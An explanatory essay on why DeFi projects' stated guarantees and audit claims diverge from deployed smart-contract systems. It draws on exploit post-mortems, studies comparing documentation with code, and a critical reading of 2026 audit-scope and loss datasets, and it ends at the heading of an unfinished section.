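# What DeFi exploit post-mortems show about gaps between stated guarantees and deployed systems

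## Smart contracts, audits and post-mortems

Decentralized finance (DeFi) consists of financial services, such as lending, trading and issuing dollar-like tokens, that run as programs on public blockchains. The programs hold users' money directly, so a flaw in one can empty it within minutes, and usually nobody can reverse the payment. *TxBench* (Abdelaziz and Ali, 2026), a study of attack records, cites a count of 967 hacks worth $9.29 billion from DefiLlama, a site that collects DeFi data. Many of the hacked projects had told users that experts had checked the code. The exchange Balancer, for example, lost users' funds in November 2025 after several firms had audited it. After a hack, someone, most often the project itself or a security firm, publishes a post-mortem describing the incident, its cause and the response. Anyone can then compare the post-mortem with the earlier assurances and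 the code to look for where they differ.

### The parts of a DeFi system

A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers. Users submit transactions, which are signed instructions such as payments. The computers group these into dated blocks and follow a common procedure to agree on the next block. In the university lecture notes *Formal Specification, Verification, and Synthesis*, Tripakis (2026) presents this as a solution to a problem of trust, because people who want money without a bank need another way to agree on who owns what.

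A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold assets and move them by fixed rules. Vitalik Buterin's 2014 proposal for Ethereum, the blockchain that made such programs common, gave the example of a shared treasury. One member can withdraw up to a set amount per day, a second member can withdraw up to another amount, the two together can withdraw anything, and the first can block the second's access. Ethereum now carries over 80 million contracts, according to Tripakis, though many are unused. Transactions on them are atomic, meaning that either every step takes effect or none does. This makes flash loans possible, which let anyone briefly use very large sums as long as they repay them within the same transaction.

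A DeFi protocol consists of several contracts that together offer one service. *Tokens All the Way Down* (2026) uses data on more than 7,000 protocols and about 18,000 liquidity pools. A liquidity pool is a shared stock of two or more tokens (units of digital currency whose balances a contract records). Depositors supply the tokens and earn fees, and traders use the pool to swap one token for another at a price set by a formula.

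Protocols also depend on things outside their own contracts. A bridge carries value between blockchains, typically by locking tokens on one chain and issuing matching tokens on another, so it needs a reliable way to confirm on the second chain what happened on the first. Bridges concentrate money. In the loss data that Bundi (2026) assembled in *Pricing the DeFi Tail*, they account for 61 of 1,075 events but $3.24 billion of the $9.45 billion lost. A price oracle supplies contracts with outside prices, which they cannot look up themselves. A lending protocol uses those prices to check whether a borrower's collateral still covers the loan.

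Most protocols keep some administrative powers, such as pausing withdrawals or changing a fee, and whoever holds the right cryptographic key can use them. A multi-signature wallet, or multisig, spreads that power among several owners and executes a transaction only when enough of them sign, such as three of five in the example from Ethereum's guide *Smart contract security*. A multisig often controls the power to replace a protocol's code. Code on Ethereum is normally permanent, so developers who want to be able to fix it split the program in two. A "proxy" contract keeps the balances and the address that users deal with, and forwards every call to a second contract that holds the logic. To upgrade, the administrators store the address of a new logic contract in the proxy, and the new code then handles users' money at the same address as before.

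The deployed system is everything that determines behavior in use: running code, settings, keys, outside services and the people who operate them. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a common title for surveys in computer security), Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) sort these parts into five layers: the network, the procedure for agreeing on blocks, the smart contracts, the financial design of the protocol, and auxiliary services, which include the website, the developers, the operators with administrative powers and the oracles.

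### What the checks consist of and deliver

An audit is a time-limited expert review of specific code at a specific version. The auditors, usually from an outside company, read the source, run analysis tools over it, sometimes test it in a sandbox, and report their findings. The audit scope defines which code, version and system parts they examined and what the report excludes. The incident path, the chain of components and actions that leads to a loss, may lie entirely outside that scope. Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) warn in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* that people often take the label "audited" as assurance about a whole project. Even within the scope, audits "won't catch every bug", according to Ethereum's guide for developers.

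A developer tests a contract by picking an input, working out what the contract should do with it, and checking that it does. This catches only the mistakes that somebody thought to look for. Fuzzing partly removes that limit. A tool generates many inputs, runs the code on them, and checks whether any of them break an invariant, which is a property that must hold in every state the system can reach, such as "assets cover liabilities". The result is either a concrete case in which the invariant fails, which is very useful, or a report that a certain number of runs found no such case.

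Formal verification replaces testing a sample of inputs with a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code, or a model of it, meets a specification under stated assumptions. Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, an essay on the technique, gives the example of the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it. One could test a million of them to check that every third one is even, but a short argument proves it for all of them. The sequence starts odd, odd, even, and because odd plus even is odd and odd plus odd is even, the next three numbers must follow the same pattern, as must every three after that. A proof about a contract similarly covers every input without running any, and a user who wants to rely on the code can read the theorem instead. This saves the user much work only if the theorem is shorter than the code and states what the user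 cares about. Buterin concedes that it is easy to fail to meet either condition.

Two further checks, bug bounties and live monitoring, continue after launch. A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to outsiders who report a vulnerability privately instead of exploiting it. Some projects scale the reward with the funds at stake. Tripakis mentions a $1 million award in 2022 to the security firm Dedaub for a flaw in Multichain, a bridge. The project can't predict how many reports it will receive or choose who sends them. Live monitoring software watches transactions as they happen and raises an alert when something looks wrong, such as a withdrawal above a threshold. An alert only helps if it reaches people who can act, often in an improvised "war room", and they have a tool to act with, such as an emergency stop that blocks the affected functions.

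OpenZeppelin's *The Secure Smart Contract Development Roadmap* advises teams to write down system-wide invariants early because testing, auditing and monitoring all depend on them. A fuzzer or prover can't check a property that nobody has written down.

### From intention to running system

In a post on X on 22 February 2026, reproduced by the news site ForkLog, Buterin defined the goal of security as minimizing the "divergence" between what a user intends and what the system does. He accepts that this definition also covers user experience. He treats security as the part that deals with rare and damaging divergences, especially those caused by an adversary.

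The idea goes back to Buterin's *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016), written two days after an attacker took about $50 million from The DAO, an organization whose assets and rules sat in a smart contract. A blockchain executes whatever the code permits, so the code alone cannot show whether a transfer was a theft or a gift. It is a theft only if the implementation differs from the intent, and intent is hard to write down. A rule that nobody may simply steal 10,000 ether (Ethereum's currency) from The DAO would have to account for transfers that members approved in return for a service, and for the possibility that someone gamed the vote. Buterin borrowed this point from AI safety researchers, who call it the complexity of value. The 2026 post applies it to simpler cases. Even "send 1 ETH to Bob" assumes that a given address is Bob's and that nobody has stolen his key, as Shibu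 reports in *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin offers new blueprint for crypto security*. Buterin therefore considers perfect security impossible and recommends redundancy, in which users express what they want in several overlapping ways and the system acts only where these agree.

An intention passes through several handovers before it becomes the behavior of a system. Suppose the founders of a lending protocol intend that depositors can get their money back, and write on the website that deposits are always available. This is a stated guarantee, which is what a project, auditor or developer tells users the system will or will not do. It may already differ from the intention, since "always" may be stronger than the founders meant. If they add "audited" or "formally verified" and point to a report, they are making an assurance claim, which is a statement that the system has a safety property, offered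 with evidence for others to rely on.

An engineer next turns the sentence into a specification, a version of the guarantee precise enough for a person or a tool to check code against. *Smart contract security guidelines*, also from Ethereum's website, recommends starting with a plain English description of what the contracts do and of any assumptions. Suppose the engineer chooses the invariant that assets cover liabilities. This differs from the original promise, because a lender that has lent all its coins to sound borrowers satisfies the invariant even though its depositors cannot withdraw today.

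The checked code comes next, and it may fail to meet the specification through an ordinary mistake. Buterin's 2016 list of early losses includes contracts that failed because of a mix-up of names. The running code is then a further step, and it may differ from the checked code because the team made a late change or because an upgrade has since pointed the proxy at new logic. Settings and surroundings come last, and they can cause harm even when the code is good. In February 2026, as Bundi recounts, a misconfigured oracle at the lending protocol Moonwell priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12, and bad debt of $1.78 million followed within minutes. Gattermayer and colleagues give three more cases from the first half of 2026: an off-chain signing key at the bridge Taiko, a third-party script on the website of the betting market Polymarket, and, at the stablecoin issuer Resolv, credentials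 that led from a code-hosting account through cloud servers to the authority to create tokens.

People who work on formal verification divide such failures into two kinds. In a specification-to-implementation gap, the system does not do what the specification requires, as with a contract that has a mixed-up name. In a world-to-specification gap, the system meets the specification, but the specification leaves out something people wanted or assumes something untrue about the system's surroundings. The imaginary lender with no cash on hand is an example. Moonwell's failure was a specification-to-implementation gap if the specification required a correctly configured oracle, but a world-to-specification gap if it merely assumed that prices would be correct, since that assumption was false.

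A proof can close the gap between specification and implementation for the code it covers, but it leaves the gap between the specification and the world unchanged. Hirai (2026) discusses this limit in a conference talk, *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, as AI makes proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, much easier to produce. Someone still has to compare the definitions in the proof with what they know of reality, and Hirai's first suggestion is to use programming languages simple enough to describe in a few pages.

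### How far to trust the record

DeFi incidents provide unusually good evidence about failed guarantees. Zhou and colleagues call them a "transparent, broad, timestamped, and nonrepudiable dataset", the first of its kind in information security. Each transaction is dated and permanently recorded, and analysts can replay it. The running code is also public, at least as machine-readable bytecode. Ethereum does not require projects to publish the human-readable source, but many do. Many audit reports are public too, and can identify the version of the code reviewed. Outsiders can therefore test large parts of a post-mortem without the project's help, which is rarely possible after a data breach at a bank.

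*A Framework for Digital Asset Risks with Insurance Applications* (2024) describes blockchain loss data as complete, automatically captured and verifiable. That description fits the ledger but not the databases people build from it. Abdelaziz and Ali reconstructed the 1,850 transactions that two public databases cite as attacks. They accepted a transaction as an attack only if it took value from accounts outside the attacker's control and had some support beyond the citation. Only 1,012 passed, and the two databases had just 197 transactions in common. For the 2023 attack on the lender Euler, one database reports a loss of $200 million and lists six transactions, which together took $198.1 million. The other reports a loss of $197 million but lists a single transaction, which took $8.7 million. A citation that failed the test isn't necessarily false, since 162 transactions were excluded only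 because they lacked further evidence, but incident counts based on such lists are likely to contain errors.

The ledger also doesn't record much of what happens off the chain. Of the 166 transactions that the study attributes to stolen keys, 121 are plain transfers, which look the same on the chain whether the thief or the owner made them. Readers mostly depend on the company that lost the key to explain how it got out.

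That company has a reputation to protect, and so do its auditors. A project benefits from describing an attack as sophisticated, and an auditor benefits from showing that the component that failed was outside the review. Security firms write many of the independent analyses and also sell the remedies. Gattermayer and colleagues conclude that most of the audited projects in their sample failed outside the audited parts. That conclusion is convenient for auditors, and the paper discloses that two of its three authors work for a firm that sells audits. One person coded each incident's scope, with no second reader. The conclusion may well be right, and anyone can check the underlying reports.

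Selection can bias the record at several points. Bundi merged seven sources and found a second source for only half of the 1,075 events; small losses and privately settled ones are missing. A later survey, also titled *SoK* (2025), kept only well-documented incidents, 50 in total, so its lessons come from projects that document incidents well. Unpublished audits might also differ from published ones. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019) reports no obvious difference between the two among its own firm's audits, but the unpublished reports of the two other firms it studied were unavailable.

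Post-mortems are much better evidence of how a particular guarantee failed than of how often guarantees fail. Their most serious omission is the cases where nothing was lost. When an auditor finds a flaw before launch, it goes in the audit report and the developers fix it, and nobody writes a post-mortem for a protocol that runs for five years without trouble. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) counts 218 incidents, 105 of them at protocols with at least one earlier public audit. That count cannot show whether audits make a difference, because it leaves out the protocols that lost nothing, audited or not, and does not include how much money each group held or for how long. Gattermayer and colleagues say their own data has the same limit and cannot be used to estimate how effective audits are.

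## Turning a promise into something that can be checked

Anyone judging an assurance claim has to find the sentence that makes the promise and then check whether the code enforces it, which it often doesn't.

### Promises and code in the 2017 token sales

In *Coin-Operated Capitalism*, Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for fifty of the largest initial coin offerings of 2017, which together raised about $2.6 billion. In an initial coin offering, a team sells newly created tokens to fund a product it usually hasn't built yet. Promoters of these projects argued that code could protect buyers the way law and contracts protect shareholders, so the researchers read each project's white paper, sale terms and marketing, then checked whether its smart contracts contained the same protections.

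Code was available for 45 projects. Forty of these promised to limit the supply of tokens, and 29 of those had a limit in the code. Nineteen promised to destroy some tokens, which makes the rest scarcer, and twelve had code to do so. The gap was widest for vesting, a waiting period before insiders can sell their tokens, which keeps founders from cashing out and leaving. Thirty-six projects promised vesting, but only eleven had code for it.

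The researchers also checked whether teams could change a token's code after the sale. Twelve of the fifty could, and only four of those twelve disclosed this in their promotional material. Polybius, a planned digital bank, told buyers that it would amend its contract to add voting, after which changes would need two-thirds of the votes. But the code let the team propose a replacement contract, which took effect after three days for every holder who had not opted out.

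A promise can be kept even if it isn't coded, because a founder can choose not to sell and a court may enforce the sale terms. Cohney and colleagues also worked as a "sophisticated, but time-constrained, investor" would, and they accept that they may have missed some protections. The counts therefore show how often buyers were relying on the team's word when they may have thought they were relying on code. Buyers don't seem to have minded whether vesting was coded. Projects that promised it had better returns than those that didn't, but whether they had coded it made no consistent difference.

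### Automated comparison of text and code

Reading fifty projects took four authors and ten research assistants, and later researchers have tried to automate the work. *DeFiAligner* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sorts mismatches into three kinds: the documentation describes something the code doesn't do, the code does something the documentation omits, or both cover the same thing but conflict.

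*Hyperion* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer list, with seven types of mismatch between what a website claims and what the contract does. The researchers began with 576 blockchain applications that two listing sites had marked as risky, found working websites for 321, and identified mismatches in 54, from which they defined the seven types. They then built a tool, also called Hyperion, to detect them. A language model extracts claims from the website, such as a fee rate. A second program works out what the contract can do by symbolic execution, which means running the code with algebraic symbols in place of particular inputs. This program needs only the bytecode, so it also works on projects that hide their source code. The researchers ran the tool on 835 further applications and checked a sample of its warnings by hand.

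| What the website tells users | What the contract does or allows | Warnings | Correct in the checked sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rate of reward | The rate varies | 22 | 20 of 22 |
| No fee, or a certain fee | It charges a fee, or a different one | 77 | 38 of 44 |
| A lock on the project's funds for a stated time | The owner can change the time | 15 | 15 of 15 |
| A fixed token supply, or nothing about a limit | The owner can create more | 159 | 46 of 60 |
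| Nothing about withdrawals by the owner | The owner can withdraw the contract's funds | 223 | 66 of 67 |
| Nothing about pausing | The owner can pause trading | 51 | 34 of 34 |
| Permanent collectibles, or nothing about storage | The data sits on an ordinary web server | 98 | 49 of 49 |

Overall, 92% of the checked warnings were correct. Nobody knows how many mismatches the tool missed in this larger set. It found 84% of them in the original 54 applications, but the team had derived its definitions from those same applications, so the figure probably overstates how well the tool does on others. It did worst on rewards, where it missed seven of nineteen cases.

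Hyperion flagged 459 of the 835 applications, but the table doesn't show that all of them broke their promises, because many warnings concern things the website left out. Two of the seven warning types, withdrawals by the owner and pausing, cover only cases where the website doesn't mention the feature, and they account for 274 of the 645 warnings. Three other types also include omissions. Failing to disclose that the owner can take everyone's money is serious, but failing to disclose a pause button is much less so, since pausing is also a standard safety measure. The rule for locked funds even produces a warning when the website admits that the owner can change the lock. Some contradictions are clear, however. Cryptoz Universe advertised digital collectibles that would "live forever" but kept their data on a web server, and the collectibles became inaccessible when the server shut down.

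Gan and colleagues tested their tool on 92 malicious tokens and 27 normal ones. Using GPT-4 to read the text, it found 92% of the malicious tokens, and 97% of its warnings were right. Because they couldn't get complete documentation for each token, they used the general standard for Ethereum tokens instead. The test measured departures from that standard rather than from what each project had told its users. The tool also caught 18 of 20 fake trading programs, which promised profits but only sent the user's money away. That sample contained no honest programs, so the test couldn't measure the rate of false alarms.

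Their most instructive case is Uranium Finance, an exchange that lost over $50 million in April 2021. Its documentation correctly stated the rule that protects a pool of two tokens, which is that a trade must not reduce the product of the two balances. The contract checked this rule, but the developers had changed a constant in one part of the calculation and not in another, so the check allowed trades it should have blocked. GPT-4 detected the inconsistency, but GPT-3.5 did not.

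Later changes to a protocol also come with promises. Many protocols let token holders vote on proposals through a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. Each proposal has a description for voters to read and code that runs if the vote passes, but nothing forces the description to match the code. In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 10,190 executed proposals on Ethereum, simulated 9,098 of them, and compared the resulting actions with the descriptions. Their tool flagged 671 proposals, and manual review confirmed 544 mismatches. The researchers judged 69 of these malicious and 475 careless. One Fei DAO proposal described a swap of 34,038 tokens for 94,000 dollar-pegged tokens, but its code would have transferred administrative control of the protocol. At Aggregated Finance, voters approved a large transfer described only by the letter "a".

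On 3,864 proposals that two experts had labeled, the tool found 98.3% of the mismatches, and 81.7% of its warnings were right. The experts had labeled 23% of those proposals as mismatched, whereas the wider scan flagged under 7%, so the true rate remains uncertain. The paper's clearest lesson is to check each action separately. In a trial on 144 proposals, GPT-4o caught 46.6% of the bad ones when asked whether the code hid anything that the description didn't mention, and 83.0% when it had to find the words that justified each action. A human reviewer can do the same by listing what the code can do and looking for the sentence in the description that covers each item.

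Similar conflicts occur outside finance. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) reports 160 confirmed inconsistencies in one collection of add-on "skills" for AI agents, including 73 in which the documentation promised behavior that the code did not deliver. *DocPrism* (2025), on comments in ordinary software, gives the example of a function whose comment promises the highest index plus one, while the code returns the index without adding one. Either the comment or the code could be wrong, and the researchers deliberately don't decide which. Once a mismatch is found, someone still has to decide whether the text or the code counts as the promise.

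### "Code is law" and "spec is law"

One answer is that the code always defines what users are owed. This is the stronger form of the slogan "code is law". The modest form only describes how a blockchain works. Under the stronger form, any text that disagrees with the code is just a poor description of it, so no gap between promise and code can exist. An auditor would have nothing to compare the code with, and every contract would pass.

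The DAO, whose loss in 2016 prompted Buterin's essay, adopted the stronger form. Under its published terms, the code governed and no other document could add to the code's guarantees. Those terms gave members little ground for complaint after the attack, since the code had allowed the withdrawals. Most of the Ethereum community still called the withdrawals theft. In July 2016 most of the network adopted a change to the blockchain that moved the money to a contract where members could reclaim it. A minority rejected the change and kept running the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic.

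The minority took the logically consistent position that if people can reverse an outcome they dislike, the code was never the final authority. But the majority's reaction makes sense only if The DAO had promised something its code did not enforce, roughly that members' money would leave only as the members had decided. Nobody had written that promise in a form that took precedence over the code, so people had to agree on it after the money had gone. They managed this for one very large and obvious loss, but agreeing would be much harder over a disputed fee or an ambiguous interest payment.

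In January 2026, DL News reported, Daejun Park, a security researcher at the investment firm a16z crypto, argued that "code is law" should give way to "spec is law". Developers would write down in advance what a protocol must never do and build those rules into the contracts. The contracts would revert any transaction that would break a rule, cancelling all its effects. The same rules can also serve as the specification for a formal proof before launch. With run-time checks, developers have to foresee only the result they want to prevent, not the flaw that would cause it. Park claimed that almost every exploit so far would have tripped such a check.

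That claim relies on hindsight, because it is easy to name a rule that an attack broke once the attack is known. Uranium already ran such a check on every trade, but the check was wrong. The main objection to the proposal is that someone must still write the right specification and then code it correctly.

Even specialists find it difficult to turn a promise into a rule that can be checked. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025) examines a verification report on Safe, a multisig wallet. The report listed 25 properties in English, and the verification firm Certora had marked all of them as true. GPT-5 gave a different answer on 14, which the researchers then investigated. In seven of these, the English sentence did not match the formal rule that Certora's software had checked, so nobody had proved the guarantee that a user would read. There may be more mismatches among the other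 11 properties, which the researchers did not examine closely.

### "Your deposits are always fully backed"

Suppose the imaginary lender advertises "your deposits are always fully backed", and its engineer again starts with "assets cover liabilities". The lender owes depositors 1,000,000 dollar tokens. Its contract holds 200,000 of them and has lent the other 800,000 to a borrower, who pledged 500 ether as collateral.

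| What counts as backing | Assets | Backing |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the contract | 200,000 | 20% |
| Those tokens plus the loan at face value | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Those tokens plus the loan, up to the value of its collateral, with ether at $2,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| The same, with ether at $1,500 | 950,000 | 95% |

The engineer must first decide which assets count. Counting only the tokens in the contract would rule out lending altogether. Counting loans at face value would hide a loss whenever the collateral is worth less than the debt. A reasonable compromise is to count each loan at whichever is smaller:

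*tokens held + the sum, over all loans, of the smaller of (debt) and (collateral × price) ≥ total owed to depositors, including interest*

This formula needs a price, but the advertisement doesn't specify its source. An oracle might report $2,000 per ether when a forced sale of 500 ether would bring in less than that for each one. If the oracle is misconfigured, as Moonwell's was, the invariant will be wrong too. The specification therefore has to name the price source and state what happens if its price is stale or missing.

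"Always" is even harder to check. Balances can be briefly out of line during a transaction, for instance between a flash loan going out and coming back, so it makes sense to check them at the end of each transaction. But if ether falls from $2,000 to $1,500 while nobody is using the contract, the backing drops to 95% and there is no transaction to revert. The advertised promise is therefore broader than what the code can enforce. At most, the code can ensure that no transaction turns a fully backed lender into an underfunded one, at the price the oracle reports.

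The formula also doesn't capture the word "your" in the promise. It compares totals, so it would still hold if a bug moved one depositor's balance to another. Protecting each depositor requires a second invariant, for example that a balance can fall only when its owner withdraws or transfers it.

Finally, the contract needs a rule for what happens once the backing is at 95%. A check that requires full backing after every transaction would block all withdrawals. It would also reject a repayment of 20,000 from the borrower, because that would raise the backing only to 97%. If the contract instead allows withdrawals in full, the last depositors to leave bear the whole loss of 50,000. A third option is to cut every balance by 5%. The engineer can code any of these rules, but the founders have to choose one and tell depositors which it is.

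## Finding out what an audit covered

Once the founders of the imaginary lender have settled these rules, they will probably pay for an audit and put the word "audited" on their website. Publishing an audit appears to raise a token's price. *Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Assurance* (2023) tracked token prices around the release of 483 audit reports and found an average gain of about 10% over two days, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. Projects choose when to publish, so other good news may explain part of the gain. Some risk measures also treat an audit as a yes-or-no fact. *ASRI* (2026), an index of systemic risk in cryptocurrency markets, scores the danger from faulty contracts as the percentage of active protocols with no audit. A protocol with one four-year-old audit of one contract therefore counts the same as a protocol whose entire current code five firms have reviewed,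 and a reader has to open the reports to tell them apart.

### Reading an audit report

The most important thing to find is the exact code the auditors read. Teams usually keep their source in a repository, an archive that records every version. Each version has a commit hash, an identifier calculated from its contents, so changing a single character changes the hash. With the repository and the hash, anyone can retrieve the code the auditors saw. The list of audited files matters too, since the repository may also hold contracts the audit didn't cover.

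Exclusions usually appear beside the file list or in a disclaimer near the end. An audit of the imaginary lender might cover all of its lending contract but exclude the price oracle, even though the promise that deposits are "fully backed" depends on that oracle.

An audit's date shows which changes came too late for the auditors to see. Team Finance lost about $14.5 million in 2022 through a function that its developers had added after the audit, according to *Do We Agree on What an "Audit" Is?* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson, 2026). After an attack on the protocol Beanstalk the same year, its auditor said that nobody had audited the governance code involved before its release.

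Finally, the report should give the status of each finding: fixed, still open, or "acknowledged", which usually means that the team knows about the problem but has not fixed it. A fix is new code, so the auditors need to check it and give the hash of the corrected version. Low-severity findings also deserve attention. Uranium Finance's auditors noticed its faulty arithmetic before the 2021 attack, but at first they rated it low. The team later understood the danger and wrote a fix, but the attack came shortly before the fixed version went live. BetterBank lost about $5 million in 2025 to another flaw rated low. The team had not fully applied the patch its auditors supplied.

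Many audit reports omit information that readers need to tell what was covered. Qasse and colleagues examined 160 reports from 26 large audit firms. All of them described their findings in detail and 90% had a section on scope, but only 72% gave the status of each finding, 53% stated limitations and 26% defined their severity levels. About 9% described the assumed threats or listed who held administrative powers. Only one report had a section identifying the code version. That count is probably too low, because the researchers worked largely from section headings and may have missed hashes printed in tables. Unclear scope can lead to disputes after an exploit. After Cork Protocol lost $12 million in 2025, people argued publicly about what had been out of scope, and leaked documents from at least one audit firm contained no commit hashes.

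ERC-7512, a standard proposed in 2023 and still a draft three years later, would put some of this information on the blockchain. Gattermayer and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the draft, list its contents as the chain, the deployed contract, the time, a hash and a link. This would connect an audit to the address that holds the money, which an ordinary report often fails to do. But a proxy keeps its address when its code changes, so an entry could stay attached to the address after the audited code has been replaced. The listed fields also don't include exclusions or open findings, so a user would still have to follow the link to find them.

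### Audit scope in 135 incidents

Gattermayer and colleagues compared audit reports with incidents on a larger scale. They looked for attacks on DeFi and related projects between 1 January and 29 June 2026, using DefiLlama's list of hacks, posts on X, project statements and exploit databases. They classed an incident as confirmed if at least two independent lines of evidence supported it, and as likely if the evidence favored it but an important part of that evidence was indirect. After removing unconfirmed cases and duplicates, they had 122 confirmed and 13 likely incidents, with total reported losses of $939.86 million and a median loss of $413,000.

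They found a public audit from before the incident for 68 of the 135 incidents. They searched and found none for 35, and the evidence was too incomplete to tell for the other 32. They then read the reports for the 68 and judged whether the incident path was in scope for any of them.

| Incident path | Incidents | Reported loss | Share of loss | Share without the two largest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
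| Outside every audit scope they found | 46 | $680.97 million | 94.4% | 72.1% |
| Inside at least one | 20 | $35.21 million | 4.9% | 24.4% |
| Unresolved | 2 | $5.07 million | 0.7% | 3.5% |

The two largest cases are KelpDAO and Drift, which lost $292 million and $285 million through failures in keys and outside services. Removing them from both the outside-scope losses and the total leaves $103.97 million out of $144.24 million, or 72.1%. The outside-scope share of incidents hardly changes, from 46 of 68 to 44 of 66. Without these two, the average loss was about $2.4 million outside the scope and $1.8 million inside it. The evidence that outside-scope failures cost far more therefore depends on two attacks in April 2026.

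The "outside scope" category also covers different kinds of incident. Some involved keys, websites or servers, which a normal code review leaves out. Others involved contracts that the auditors could have reviewed if asked, such as later versions. The paper does not divide the 46 between these two groups, although a team would need better key management for the first and another audit for the second. A bug in a contract that no auditor has read is both outside scope and a contract bug, which probably helps explain an apparent conflict with Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security Report* (2026), in which the security firm attributes 44 of 67 incidents to contract bugs.

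The classification rules could push the result either way. An incident counted as inside if any audit probably covered the affected code, even if the researchers could not match the exact version. It counted as outside if one audit clearly didn't cover the path and no other audit was known to cover it, even if the contents of another audit were unclear. Only one person classified the incidents, so nobody checked these judgments independently. The researchers also have a commercial interest, since their firm, ack3, sells both ordinary audits and reviews with an AI scan that looks beyond the agreed scope. The paper mentions this scan while discussing which methods its findings favor.

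In some of the 20 inside-scope cases, the auditors may have reported the flaw to a team that left it in place. Where Gattermayer and colleagues couldn't match the version, the code may have changed after the audit. *Wrong Attack Surface*, an article on the crypto-hack news site rekt.news, describes the 20 cases as incidents "the relevant audit should have caught and didn't", but the researchers don't claim that.

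For these 20 cases, the researchers measured the time since the closest relevant audit, keeping the original date even if auditors later added a list of fixes. The gaps ranged from 3 to 56 months, with a median of 18. Three were under six months, nine were between 6 and 23 months, and eight were two years or more. For two of the three most recent audits, at Makina Finance and Ekubo Protocol, the researchers verified the hash of the reviewed code, so an out-of-date audit is an unlikely explanation there. If the code and its surroundings haven't changed, a two-year-old audit still describes them, and a flaw may have been there from the start. The median doesn't show that risk grows with an audit's age, because that would require a comparison with audits at protocols that lost nothing.

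Other organizations give different totals for the same six months because they count different things. Among the figures that rekt.news collected, QuillAudits' *Quill Ledger* (2026) lists the fewest incidents, 87, with losses of $935.3 million, because it covers only DeFi. *Hack3D* (2026), from the security firm CertiK, which also covers phishing and compromised wallets, lists the most, 344, with losses of $1.315 billion. CertiK's incident count is about four times QuillAudits', but its dollar total is only about 40% higher, because losses at KelpDAO and Drift make up 44% of CertiK's total and 62% of QuillAudits'.

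Some agreement between sources is also misleading. The bug bounty company Immunefi published the same $972 million total as the analytics firm TRM Labs because it was quoting TRM. *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*, Immunefi's separate ranking of blockchains, counts an attack across several chains in full for each one, so adding up the chains overstates the loss. rekt.news averages the totals, but they use different definitions, so the average doesn't estimate any particular quantity. None of these totals covers the second half of the year, and Hacken puts the third quarter alone at $1.18 billion across 107 incidents. Supply chains, contracts and keys were the main causes that quarter, so the pattern from the first half may not hold for 2026 as a whole.

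### What auditors report and what causes losses

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, by Stefan Beyer of the audit firm Oak Security, makes a broader comparison. It compares 23,818 findings published by 22 audit firms between January 2022 and March 2026 with 218 incidents from rekt.news' archive. The incidents cost $7.76 billion in total. Software sorted the findings into about twenty categories by their titles and surrounding text, with a language model handling many of the harder ones. The table adds each cause's share of incidents, calculated from Beyer's counts.

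| Category | Share of findings | Share of incidents | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the contract's logic | 14.6% | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Access control (who may call a function) | 9.8% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| Arithmetic | 5.4% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Oracle and price manipulation | 4.3% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
| Reentrancy (calling a contract again before it has updated its records) | 2.1% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
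| Stolen private keys | negligible | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Phishing and social engineering | negligible | 5.5% | 19.5% |

Beyer's main conclusion is that auditors mostly report one kind of problem while another causes most of the damage. Stolen keys, phishing, compromised suppliers and attacks on governance account for 49.6% of losses and 31.7% of incidents, but code reviewers rarely write about them because most leave no trace in the source code. The loss figure includes the theft of $1.44 billion from Bybit in February 2025. Bybit is a centralized exchange rather than a DeFi protocol, and without that theft the share of losses falls to about 38%.

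A mismatch between audit findings and losses doesn't show that auditors are looking in the wrong place. If auditors find many logic errors and developers fix them before launch, logic errors will be common in audit reports but cause few losses. The same pattern would appear if most of the logic errors were harmless, and 60% of all findings were in the two lowest severity classes. Beyer acknowledges that the findings and losses come from different populations and that neither dataset should be treated as a sample of the other.

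Several of the paper's statements don't match its own tables. It describes the share of findings rated critical or high as stable, at 15% to 17% in every complete year, but the yearly figures are 22.7% for 2022, 16.8% for 2023, 16.0% for 2024 and 15.0% for 2025. Only the last three years fit that range, and the share fell by a third over all four. In *The State of Web3 Security 2022* (2026), a summary on its website, Oak Security writes that the share has stayed "near 17%" for four years and infers that code is not measurably improving. The fall doesn't prove that code is improving, because the share also depends on how many minor points auditors write up and on which firms publish, and the number of publishing firms rose from twelve in 2022 to seventeen in 2024. The summary also gives 52% instead of 49.6% for losses through people and keys, and it advertises the firm's reviews of operational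 security.

A second error concerns the twelve largest losses at protocols with an earlier audit. According to Beyer, nine had causes outside the normal scope of a contract audit, and three (Nomad, Euler and Qubit) did not. The table of these incidents supports only eight:

- four thefts of private keys, at Poloniex, Harmony, Heco and Orbit
- the phishing of Bybit's signers
- stolen cloud credentials at Mixin
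- a governance attack at Beanstalk
- a signature flaw at BNB Bridge

The twelfth case is FEI/Rari, which lost $80 million through reentrancy. Auditors have looked for that flaw for years, so the case belongs with the code failures. Even a count of eight may be too high, because Beanstalk's governance rules were contract code, which an auditor could have reviewed.

The classification of causes is also inconsistent. Beyer's list of large cases includes the $586 million BNB Bridge loss as a signature attack, but the table of causes gives only $516 million for all signature attacks. Beyer also describes the $624 million theft from the Ronin bridge as a compromise of keys, but the 2022 total for attacks through people and keys is only $502 million, so it cannot include Ronin. Moving Ronin into that category would raise that category's share of all losses from 49.6% to about 58%. The paper's broad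 claim that stolen keys and deceived employees cause a large part of the damage still holds, but its exact percentages are unreliable.

### Comparing audited and unaudited protocols

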